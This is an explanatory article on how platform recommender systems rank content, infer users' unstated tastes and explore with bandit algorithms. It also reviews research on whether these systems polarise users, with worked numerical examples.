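# How recommender systems learn private preferences, and whether this polarises users

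## How a recommender system works and what polarisation means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. The Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage, Google News and TikTok's "For You" page all use one, because there are far more posts, videos and articles than anyone could look through. Most large platforms choose items by predicting how a user will react to each one, based on how that user and similar users reacted in the past.

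Critics have said for years that choosing content this way splits the public into hostile camps. This claim raises three separate questions. How does a platform work out tastes that its users never stated? Do platforms show people provocative content (lawful material likely to draw strong reactions because it angers or divides) in order to discover those tastes? And does either the learning or the ranking by expected reactions divide users? The answer to the third question depends heavily on what "divide" means, and researchers have used "polarisation" to mean several different things.

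### From upload to feed

Platforms differ in how they choose which items to show a user, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common sequence, pieced together from company blogs, papers by platform employees, press investigations and leaked documents. First, moderation software removes items that break the platform's rules or marks them for lower placement. A fast, rough selection then narrows the remaining items to about 500 candidates for a particular user. A slower, more accurate model ranks those candidates, and a final pass adjusts the order. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives the same four stages. The rough selection removes the most items. On YouTube, it narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*.

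X (2026), the company formerly called Twitter, has published code and documentation for its main feed that show in some detail how a post reaches users. On X, the new complaint goes into a store of recent posts. The system assembles a feed only when somebody opens the app. It loads that person's recent reactions and list of followed accounts, then gathers recent posts by those accounts from the store. It also searches the rest of the platform for posts that match the user's history. One part of a model turns that history into a list of numbers, another part turns each post into a list of the same kind, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The complaint can therefore reach a stranger who follows nobody in the town but has replied to a lot of posts about traffic.

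Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability of 15 different reactions, such as a like, reply, block or report, and a formula combines these estimates into one score. The system lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise fill the screen, selects the highest-scoring posts, and checks them once more for spam and violence before showing them.

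The model in X's design scores each post independently of the other candidates. This makes scores consistent and easy to store, but ranking alone can't prevent a monotonous feed. As Thorburn and colleagues note, the top items might all concern the same political story if that story causes outrage and so draws a lot of reactions. This is why the system makes a final adjustment for variety.

The system adds the user's reaction to their history, which the model uses the next time they open the app, and to the data engineers use to train later versions of the model. A post that nobody saw adds nothing to either, so a system that only showed its best guesses would learn little about other posts.

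Exploitation means showing the items the system currently expects to do best with a user. Exploration means showing items whose appeal to that user is uncertain, to learn from the user's reaction or lack of one. Bandit algorithms, a family of methods for repeated choices, balance the two.

### The scoring formula

Platform companies care about revenue and about whether people come back next year. But an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nobody has a good way to connect the choice of a single post with goals that distant. Engagement is much handier. The word covers recorded reactions to content, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, and the platform gets some evidence of it, or of its absence, for every post in the feed. So engagement serves as a stand-in for the distant goals, and the core of the ranking step is usually a weighted sum:

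score = sum over reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

The probability is specific to one user and one post. The weight reflects how much the platform values that type of reaction, and is usually the same for everyone, though some platforms vary it by user.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A calm post about the street closure then scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20, while a heated one scores 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54.

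| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Heated post | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

With a reply weight of 10, the heated post ranks far above the calm one, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it. With equal weights the calm post ranks higher, and the order flips at a reply weight of 1.5. The formula doesn't include tone. Angry posts can rise without anyone deciding that they should, as long as people reply to them and the platform gives replies enough weight.

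Weights can also be negative, and X subtracts for predicted blocks, mutes and reports. Suppose a report had a weight of −20 in the example, and the user had a 0.02 chance of reporting the heated post and no chance of reporting the calm one. The heated post would lose 0.40 and fall to 0.14, below the calm one. Whether engagement ranking favours heated material therefore depends partly on the weights. X released its own in August 2026, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code, explains that these weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, so it is a common misreading that one actual report cancels a fixed number of actual likes.

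Real formulas are more complicated than this. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, YouTube mainly uses expected watch time, which is a prediction in minutes, not a probability. Thorburn and colleagues found no platform that ranks purely by engagement; most add terms that, for example, penalise probable low-quality news. Companies also revise the weights. If designers make the like button bigger, more people press it, and a like is then weaker evidence of how much they valued the post.

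The invented probabilities are also higher than real ones. According to the Knight essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5 percent. Predictions about one person and one post are usually wrong. Predictions are more accurate in the aggregate, about which posts will become widely popular and which small audience will respond to a niche post.

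### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Two metaphors dominate the debate about how recommender systems affect politics. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001, and the activist Eli Pariser introduced "filter bubble" in 2011. Both describe people who mostly see information that agrees with them. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) attribute echo chambers mainly to users' own choices about whom to follow and what to read, and filter bubbles mainly to software that selects content based on users' past behaviour.

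This distinction is useful, but researchers don't keep to it. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, separate the terms by scale. They use "filter bubble" for what surrounds one person and "echo chamber" for an environment that reinforces a group's opinions. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) uses "echo chamber" for both.

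The measurements vary even more than the definitions. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, list three attempts to measure filter bubbles: the gap between people's opinions and their neighbours' in a simulated network, the share of a person's news visits that go to sites of the opposite slant, and the average slant of the videos YouTube recommends. A platform could look alarming on one measure and harmless on another. They propose dropping the metaphors and measuring what a platform shows, what users engage with and what users think. That seems right, because people who disagree about "filter bubbles" are often relying on measurements of different things.

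### Four things called polarisation

"Polarisation" also has many definitions, and Pappalardo and colleagues cite a count of at least twelve in use. Four of them cover most of the argument about recommender systems. Two concern content, and two concern people's minds.

Segregated exposure means that different groups of users see different things. A content cluster is a set of items that a platform shows mostly to one group and rarely to others. Measuring segregated exposure requires a record of what appeared on people's screens, which outsiders seldom have. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, and had data on every active adult user in the United States. Software placed each user on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and gave each page or group the average score of its audience. Sources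 at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. In the summer of 2020, the median user got 50.4 percent of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from sources that leaned the other way. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from their own side. These figures include non-political posts, such as friends' holiday photographs, and political posts made up only 6.9 percent of the median user's feed.

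Segregated consumption means that groups differ in what they click, watch or read. Researchers can measure it person by person, from browsing records, or outlet by outlet. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) measured it by outlet. It placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and calculated how widely each news site's visitors were spread along it. The average variance was 2.92 for visits made without Google and 3.59 for visits through Google Search, so the search engine brought each site a somewhat more mixed readership.

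Ideological polarisation is the spread of political opinions towards opposite extremes. Surveys measure it by asking people where they stand on issues or on a left–right scale. Researchers then look at how spread out the answers are or, for an individual, how far the answer is from the middle. They can't rely on the average, because if everyone starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and half later move to 0 and half to 10, the average is still 5.

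Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Survey researchers often measure it by asking respondents to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and taking the difference between the two ratings. The result can depend on which opponents the question names, since someone may feel warmly towards supporters of a rival party but coldly towards people who disagree with them about abortion.

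Any of the four can rise without the others. Gardeners and anglers, for example, may have segregated exposure, with almost entirely separate feeds, without disagreeing about anything. Consumption can also be more segregated than exposure. Robertson and colleagues recorded what a few hundred American volunteers saw on Google Search and what they went on to read, scoring news sites from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The participants' own choices were more partisan than the results pages. In 2018 the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat was 0.062 for the results they saw, 0.106 for the results they followed and 0.206 for all the news they read online. Feeds don't respond to a typed query as search engines do, so this result can't be assumed to hold for social media.

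Changing what people see does not necessarily change their opinions. During the 2020 election, Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting Facebook users, ranking like-minded sources lower in the treatment group's feeds for three months. Such sources made up 36.2 percent of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the control group. Neither ideological extremity nor affective polarisation changed measurably, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. However, three months may be too short for political opinions to shift, and the average could hide large changes in a few people.

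Feelings can also change without opinions changing. Two groups may hold the same views on tax as they did ten years ago but like each other much less. In principle, hostility could even rise because people see a more mixed range of material, if what they see from the other side is its most extreme. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* tested this and found no increase in dislike of the opposing party's supporters, even among strong partisans. Hostility towards people with different views on some policy issues did rise slightly, but that effect disappeared once the analysis allowed for the number of comparisons.

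## How platforms infer private tastes from behaviour

Many platforms used to learn what people liked by asking them to rate items. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that companies have widely dropped ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. Most platforms now rely on implicit feedback, meaning behaviour from which a system infers a taste. In economists' terms, they have moved from stated preferences (what users say they want) to revealed preferences (what users' behaviour supposedly shows they want).

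### From a log of behaviour to a prediction

Platforms start with a log of who saw which post and what they did next. This log can be very detailed. X, for example, predicts whether a user will open a photo, click on the author's profile, watch a video or linger on a post ("dwell"), among other reactions. Lingering is useful to the platform because people do it without intending to reveal their tastes.

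Each user has reacted to only a tiny share of posts, so the system predicts their reactions to the rest from how similar users reacted to similar posts. *Recommended Selves* (2026) compares this to an actuary pricing a new driver's insurance based on the accidents of similar drivers.

The classic way to make "similar" precise is to give every user and every post a vector, which is just a list of numbers. The predicted appeal of a post is the inner product of the two vectors. To calculate it, the system multiplies the first number in one list by the first in the other, does the same for the second and so on, then adds up the results:

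score = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

Here u is the user's vector, v is the post's vector and k is the length of each vector. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, a user has the vector (2, −1), a post about a new cycle lane has (1.5, 0.5) and a post about pickup trucks has (−1, 1). The cycle-lane post scores 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × 0.5 = 2.5. The truck post scores 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3, so it ranks far lower.

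The numbers start out random, and during training the system adjusts them whenever a prediction turns out wrong. To turn a score into a probability, it can add a constant that reflects how rarely people like anything, say −4, and apply the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x). The cycle-lane post then has a 0.18 probability of a like. If the user does like it, the prediction was too low by 0.82, and the system moves the user's vector a small step towards the post's vector, in proportion to that error. With a step size of 0.1, the user's vector changes from (2, −1) to about (2.12, −0.96). The cycle-lane post now scores 2.70, as would any other post with the same vector. The truck post drops from −3 to −3.08, although the user did nothing with it. If the user had scrolled past the cycle-lane post instead, the error would have been −0.18 and the user's vector would have moved slightly in the opposite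 direction.

Real vectors are much longer, with hundreds or thousands of numbers on modern platforms, according to *Bridging Systems* (2023). The system learns whichever numbers help it predict reactions, so nobody decides what each one stands for, and most have no obvious meaning.

One fixed vector is a crude summary of a person, because it mixes last year's interest in wedding venues with last night's interest in football. X still uses an inner product to search the whole platform for candidates, but it ranks them with a sequence model. It first released the code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots use to predict the next word from the words before it. X adapted the code of Grok-1, an openly released language model, to predict a user's next reaction from their earlier ones.

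Roughly, a transformer of this kind converts each past reaction into a vector, calculates its relevance to the candidate post, and combines the vectors, weighting each by its relevance. Last night's football videos can therefore count heavily when the candidate is a match report and hardly at all when it is a recipe. According to X's documentation, engineers no longer write any features by hand, such as a rule that matches sports fans with sports posts. The transformer has to learn such patterns from the history of reactions.

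Meta is moving in a similar direction. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company is merging large language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads (quoted in Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). A language model can judge what a post is about from its text, so the recommender can match a new post to a user before anyone has reacted to it.

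### Traits that users never disclosed

In the example, one like for a cycle lane made trucks less likely to appear. If people who like cycle lanes also tend to vote differently from people who like trucks, the numbers that separate the two audiences will also separate the two groups of voters. This happens even if the system has no field for party membership and its designers never thought about politics. *Bridging Systems* describes these vectors as a record of a user's behaviour and, by implication, of their opinions and worldview.

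In the 2010s, researchers showed that they could predict personality, demographic traits and political views from Facebook likes. Later work inferred political leanings directly from the kind of data recommenders use. *Joint Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Learning Ideological Leaning on Twitter* (2017) placed users and news sources in the same political space, based on who was connected to whom and which sources people interacted with. *Learning Ideological Embeddings from Information Cascades* (2021) derived vectors for Reddit communities from the political news they shared, and the vectors matched the communities' known leanings. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) converts a user's history into a vector, then measures its distance from the average member of each of nine political types.

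Those three studies started from political material or news. A harder test is to infer people's politics from their conversations about other things. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had two language models guess people's political side from their posts. About 3,500 of these people were members of Debate.org who had stated their party, and about 2,000 were Reddit users whom the researchers classed as Republican or Democratic by their popularity in partisan communities. The researchers scored the guesses using macro F1, on which random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect classification gets 1.

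GPT-4o scored 0.61 when guessing a Reddit user's political leaning from their comments in a single non-political community, which isn't much better than chance. Combining its guesses across communities and counting only the most confident ones raised the score to 0.80. The same method reached 0.69 on Debate.org. Posts about religion, science and health were more revealing than posts about sport, music or fashion. Some of the most informative words were names such as Taylor Swift and Tesla, which aren't political terms but have picked up political associations. The results held up after the researchers removed posts that might have been openly political.

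The Reddit figure probably overstates how well the method works in general, since those users were active and popular in partisan communities and people with weaker views should be harder to place. But the study used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is far behind current ones, and looked only at what people wrote. Platforms also have years of clicks and viewing time, including from people who never post.

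A platform can infer a trait without naming it, but some systems contain explicit labels. Bekavac and Mayer found that, in the code X published in 2025, the language model Grok labels each post's political inclination and the system counts how many labelled posts each viewer has seen. According to the code, these counts do not affect recommendations. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a developer's blog post about the newer release, describes a step that guesses the viewer's gender and attaches a confidence score. Outsiders can't fully check how X uses such labels. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where the 2025 code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish.

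The information would remain even if the platform deleted the labels. If political leaning helps predict users' reactions, a model trained to predict them will tend to learn some stand-in for it. This is one way a platform could give left-wing and right-wing users different feeds without anyone intending it.

### Impulse and considered preference

So far "taste" has meant whatever predicts a reaction, but most people mean something else by it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) explains that recommenders predict clicks while their designers hope to identify preferences, and that the two can differ because people can click mindlessly.

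More behavioural data will not necessarily reveal what a user wants. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which shows that an observer can't learn both what someone wants and how rationally they pursue it from behaviour alone. Somebody who watches political arguments until two in the morning might love them and be acting sensibly, or might hate them and be bad at stopping. Both explanations fit the viewing history equally well, and choosing between them requires an assumption about what is good for the person.

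Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, worked out what follows if a platform wrongly assumes that people want more of whatever they consume. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and sees items one after another. After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one. The authors call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. Items are worth v on average to the considered side for as long as it remains interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing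 to it. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. This gives two formulas:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the overrun, when the considered side is finished but the impulsive side keeps scrolling. The considered side can foresee both parts, so the user doesn't open the app if the expected benefit is negative, and the session length is zero.

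Some numbers show the problem. Let v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that sees only session length would regard the second and third rows as almost equally successful, even though the user's benefit has doubled in one and nearly vanished in the other. If the platform keeps increasing moreishness because sessions are getting longer, the user eventually quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with exactly zero benefit.

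Moreish content isn't necessarily bad, because gripping items may also be more valuable. If v = 2 + 0.4p in the example, the user's benefit grows until p reaches 0.5 and then declines, while session length keeps growing until p is about 0.93. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit up to 0.5, but a bad one from there to about 0.93.

The platform in this model wants only to make its users happy, so all the harm comes from misreading them, which is the model's most useful lesson for arguments about motives. But the model is theoretical and doesn't establish which real content is moreish. It also assumes that users correctly foresee how much they will overrun, which seems generous. Real platforms have much more data than session length, and the paper suggests that even a little additional data could help to tell the cases apart.

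A more basic objection is that the model treats what people want on reflection as what they really want. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. Someone might prefer a documentary on reflection and still be right to watch the football.

### Algorithms trained on quick choices

If impulse distorts what a system learns, a system trained on hurried choices should be more distorted than one trained on careful ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by looking at people's favouritism towards their own race or gender, a bias many would disown.

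Researchers asked 981 Americans to pick four films from a list of recommendations by strangers, who were randomly given names that signalled race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about one place for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

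A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. The participants' choices showed no statistically detectable favouritism in either condition, yet the algorithms ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher after hurried choices and 1.9 places higher after unhurried ones. The paper's explanation is that an algorithm averages over many people's choices, which removes much of the noise and can turn a faint tendency into a consistent difference in rank. That makes sense, but the experiment then gives little direct support to the idea that haste made the participants themselves more biased.

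Agan and colleagues also studied Facebook. They had 662 American users share their screens, recorded the order of posts in each News Feed, and asked how much each user wanted to see each friend's post. Posts by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by friends of other races. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places. They found no detectable gap in "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends, and users reported thinking harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to react to. The researchers acknowledge that the two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that haste caused the gap in the News Feed.

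For a smaller group of 104 users, the researchers also recorded recent reactions. Friends from the user's own group wrote 44.7 percent of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9 percent of the last ten posts the user had reacted to. The feed was more segregated than users said they wanted, and their reactions were more segregated still. The study covered race and religion, and political leaning may work differently.

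### Feeds built from stated preferences

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this gap in the news that Americans aged 18 to 24 see. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar material they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but they hadn't reacted to them any more than to unreliable ones.

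Twenty of them then took part in an interview. Each picked one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and built an ideal feed for that person from a set of 15 posts. The researchers compared each feed with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook, using rank-biased overlap, a similarity measure that gives the most weight to the top of the list.

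Participants' ideal feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random feeds did (t = −2.819, p = 0.01, a medium-sized difference of 0.67 standard deviations). If stated preferences were unrelated to engagement, the ideal and random feeds should have resembled it about equally. Participants were in effect ranking some of the posts that had drawn the most engagement lower. One of them described the engagement feed as trying to generate controversy.

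This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out four people who showed no gap in the survey. The participants were building a feed for somebody else, and asking people which values should guide a feed probably encourages answers that sound virtuous. The engagement feed was also the same for everyone, whereas a real platform would have ranked posts for each user. Researchers have also run a more realistic test, ranking real Twitter posts by users' stated preferences.

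The ideal feeds contained about as wide a mix of left-wing and right-wing sources as the engagement feed did, which is some evidence against the worry that people would use more control over their feeds to shut out the other side. However, the pool of posts was politically mixed by design, and 30 percent of the participants were independents.

### Users who know they are being watched

All of these methods treat behaviour as honest, if sometimes thoughtless, but people who know that a system is learning from them can behave strategically. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues liked a conspiracy theory post and then received many similar ones, after which it would be natural to be more careful with likes. Others may like things on purpose to train the feed. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) showed that this can work, using software that interacted with TikTok videos,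 for example by liking them, to steer the feed towards chosen topics and moods.

People also hide their tastes from each other. Friends and employers can see a public like, so someone might enjoy a post but choose not to like it. If this is common, a platform that learns from public likes will underestimate demand for embarrassing or controversial material.

X created a natural experiment on this question on 12 June 2024, when it hid who had liked a post from everyone except the post's author. X presented the change as a privacy measure. A few weeks earlier, Haofei Wang, then the company's director of engineering, had said that public likes discouraged people from liking "edgy" posts, because they feared retaliation or wanted to protect their image. Wang also reminded users that liking more posts would improve their recommendations.

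In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether risky posts got more likes once likers' identities were hidden. They collected 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, covering eight weeks before the change and four weeks after it. The posts had 324 million likes in total. The risky accounts belonged to politicians, political influencers, OnlyFans creators and people listed as extremists by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation. The comparison accounts belonged to actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. If fear for their reputation had been stopping users from liking risky posts, likes for the risky accounts should have risen relative to the comparison accounts.

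The study did not detect an increase in likes on risky posts after likes became private. The estimated effect was a rise of 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.4 percent. Reposts had stayed public, so the study also compared likes with reposts of the same posts and found a change of −1 percent (from −2.5 to 0.5). Likes for the listed extremists rose by 6.4 percent relative to the comparison accounts, but not relative to reposts, which suggests that something other than privacy caused the rise.

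Chuai and colleagues argue that there was no effect at all, because every weekly estimate was within 1 percent of zero. The interval around the overall estimate is wider than that, so likes for this kind of account could have risen by a few percent, but not by a large amount.

Their survey suggests that making likes private slightly increases people's willingness to like posts on controversial topics. They asked 203 American users of X to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if likes were public and if likes were private. Privacy raised the average answer by 3 to 5 points on every controversial topic, for example from 35.5 to 40.3 for abortion. It made a detectable difference for pop culture, but not for art or for charities that fight hunger. They play down these increases because the confidence intervals for the public and private averages overlap.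 But the same people answered both questions, so the change within each person is the better test, and it was statistically significant for all the controversial topics. Still, survey answers about hypothetical behaviour are weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

For several reasons, total likes might not reveal users' reluctance to like posts publicly. Nearly half of the survey participants first heard about the change from the survey, although the main result was the same four months after the change. Authors can still see who likes their posts, so users who worry about an author's reaction may still hold back. Some users already had a second, anonymous account for liking posts privately. A small number of very active accounts, some automated, produce a large share of all likes, which could hide a change among ordinary users.

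The experiment also tested only the effect of hiding likes from other users. X itself could see every like before and after June 2024, so people who were wary of the algorithm had no new reason to be less cautious. X also learns from behaviour other than likes. Someone who lingers over an extremist's posts without liking any hides that interest from other users, but X can still use the time they spend to predict their interests.

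## How platforms try out content to learn what a user likes

A system that only exploits can get stuck on a wrong guess. Suppose it has shown a user topic A 100 times and got 30 clicks, and has shown topic B four times and got one click. The observed click rates are 30 percent and 25 percent, so it picks A. Because it no longer shows B, its estimate for B stays at 25 percent even if the user would click on B 40 percent of the time. It won't switch unless A's observed rate falls below 25 percent.

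On a real platform the problem gets worse, because engineers train the next model on users' reactions to what the last model chose. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which users and the system reinforce each other's choices. Users see an increasingly narrow set of items, and much of the platform's content goes undiscovered.

The usual measure of what a system loses through its choices is regret:

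regret after T showings = sum over t = 1 to T of (μ* − μₜ)

Here μ* is the expected reaction to the best available item and μₜ is the expected reaction to the item the system showed at step t. If the true click rates are 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, a system stuck on A adds 0.10 to its regret with every showing, or 100 missed clicks after 1,000 showings. Exploring also adds to regret whenever the system shows a worse topic. Engineers can't calculate regret on a live platform because they don't know the true rates, but theorists use it to compare rules.

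### Three bandit rules

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest bandit algorithm. It exploits most of the time and picks at random otherwise:

with probability 1 − ε, show the item with the highest observed rate; with probability ε, show a random item

If ε is 0.1 and there are two topics, B gets half of the random picks, or 5 percent of all showings. If B is better, that is enough to discover it eventually. If B is worse, with a true rate of 0.10, the rule keeps losing 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 clicks per showing unless engineers reduce ε over time. Its random picks are also as likely to try an item that has already failed a thousand times as one that nobody has seen.

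Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules direct exploration towards items the system knows little about. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published the standard version in 2002. It gives each item an index and shows the item with the highest one:

index = observed rate + √(2 ln t / n)

In this formula, t is the total number of showings so far, n is the number of times the system has shown this item, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, t is 104. Topic A's index is 0.30 + √(2 × 4.644 / 100) = 0.605, and topic B's is 0.25 + √(2 × 4.644 / 4) = 1.774, so the system shows B. B's index is above 1, the highest possible click rate, because four showings are very weak evidence.

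Each time the platform shows B, B's bonus shrinks. If the user ignored B every time, the rule would show it 26 times in a row before going back to A. That is a lot for a user who isn't interested, but engineers can reduce it by multiplying the bonus by a smaller number.

Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, uses chance more selectively than epsilon-greedy. The system keeps a probability distribution for each item's true click rate, draws one value at random from each distribution, and shows the item with the highest draw:

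draw θ for each item from Beta(clicks + 1, non-clicks + 1), then show the item with the highest θ

The beta distribution describes an unknown rate between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to each count makes all rates equally likely before any evidence. Topic A's distribution, Beta(31, 71), is narrow and centred near 0.30. Topic B's, Beta(2, 4), is so wide that B wins the draw about 52 percent of the time. If B were shown ten more times without a click, it would win only about 4 percent of the time.

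| Rule | Chance of showing B next | Chance after ten more showings of B without a click |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation only | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| UCB | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Thompson sampling | 52 percent | 4 percent |

When click rates are fixed, the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling grows only logarithmically with the number of showings, while the regret of epsilon-greedy with a constant ε grows linearly. Su and colleagues warn that this advantage may not hold on real platforms, where feedback is noisy and arrives late.

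### Choosing what to ask a new user

These rules get better with more evidence, but a system has none about somebody who has just signed up. This is called the new-user problem. Rashid, Albert and colleagues, in *Getting to Know You* (2002), studied it on MovieLens, a site that asked new members to rate some films before it recommended any. They wanted to know which films the site should ask about first.

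The most obvious way to choose films for a new user to rate is by popularity, measured by how many people have rated each film, since the user has probably seen the popular ones. But if almost everybody likes a film, the user's rating of it reveals little about their taste. Rashid and colleagues compare this to asking people whether they like vanilla ice cream.

Two other criteria measure disagreement. If pᵢ is the share of people who gave a film i stars, then:

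entropy = −sum over i of pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

variance = sum over i of pᵢ (i − average rating)²

Entropy measures, in bits, how hard it is to predict a rating, and variance measures how far apart the ratings are. Three invented films show that the two measures can produce different rankings.

| Ratings | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody gives 4 stars | 0 | 0 |
| Half give 1 star, half give 5 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
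| Equal shares give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars | 2.32 | 2.00 |

Variance and entropy both score a film as more informative when people disagree about it, because the system can't easily predict a new user's rating. When most people rate a film alike, the system can already predict what a new user will probably think of it. When people either love or hate a film, a new user's rating shows which group they belong to, and this improves many other predictions if the two groups also differ in their other tastes. Variance favours this kind of film, while entropy favours one with a wide spread of ratings. Films can divide opinion in either way without making anyone angry.

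Entropy worked badly on its own. A film with two ratings, one star and five stars, has an entropy of 1 bit but is nearly useless for finding similar users. High-entropy films were also often obscure. In a pilot study, two people each had to look through several hundred films to find ten they could rate.

Rashid and colleagues therefore multiplied entropy by popularity to estimate roughly how much information the system could expect from asking about a film. Feeds face the same trade-off, because a very revealing post is no use to the system if nobody reacts to it. The feedback rate, which is the probability that showing an item produces any reaction the platform can observe, corresponds to the probability that a user has seen the film.

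The researchers first simulated sign-ups using the past ratings of 7,335 active users. Choosing films by popularity times entropy gave the most accurate predictions for a given number of films presented, with popularity alone close behind. A personalised method, which looked for films similar to those the user had already rated, was the best at finding films that people had seen. But 57 ratings collected this way gave predictions only about as accurate as eight ratings of randomly chosen films, probably because ratings of similar films are redundant. If somebody loves one Star Trek film, for example, their ratings of the others add little information.

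They then tested several methods on 351 people who joined the site over ten days. New members saw pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten. This took an average of 1.9 pages when the site chose films by popularity, 2.3 with the personalised method, and 4.0 when it multiplied popularity by entropy but gave popularity less weight. The site's existing method, which was mostly random, took 7.0 pages, but its users had declined to join the experiment and may have differed in other ways. The live test measured only effort, so the evidence on accuracy comes from the simulation, which excluded anyone with fewer than 200 ratings.

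High entropy is only a proxy for the goal of better recommendations. In *An Active Approach to Collaborative Filtering*, Zemel and Boutilier (2003) looked directly for the new ratings that would most improve a particular user's recommendations.

### Exploration with new and little-seen videos

Large platforms also explore to find out which new uploads are good. Su and colleagues at Google distinguish user exploration (introducing people to new interests) from item exploration (recommending new or obscure items). Their experiments mainly concern item exploration, on an unnamed short-video platform with billions of users.

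Platforms usually test a change by giving it to one group of users and comparing them with a control group. This doesn't work well for item exploration because both groups draw on the same stock of videos. If exploration helps an unknown video find an audience, the control group can see it too. The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5 percent of users saw only a particular 5 percent of videos.

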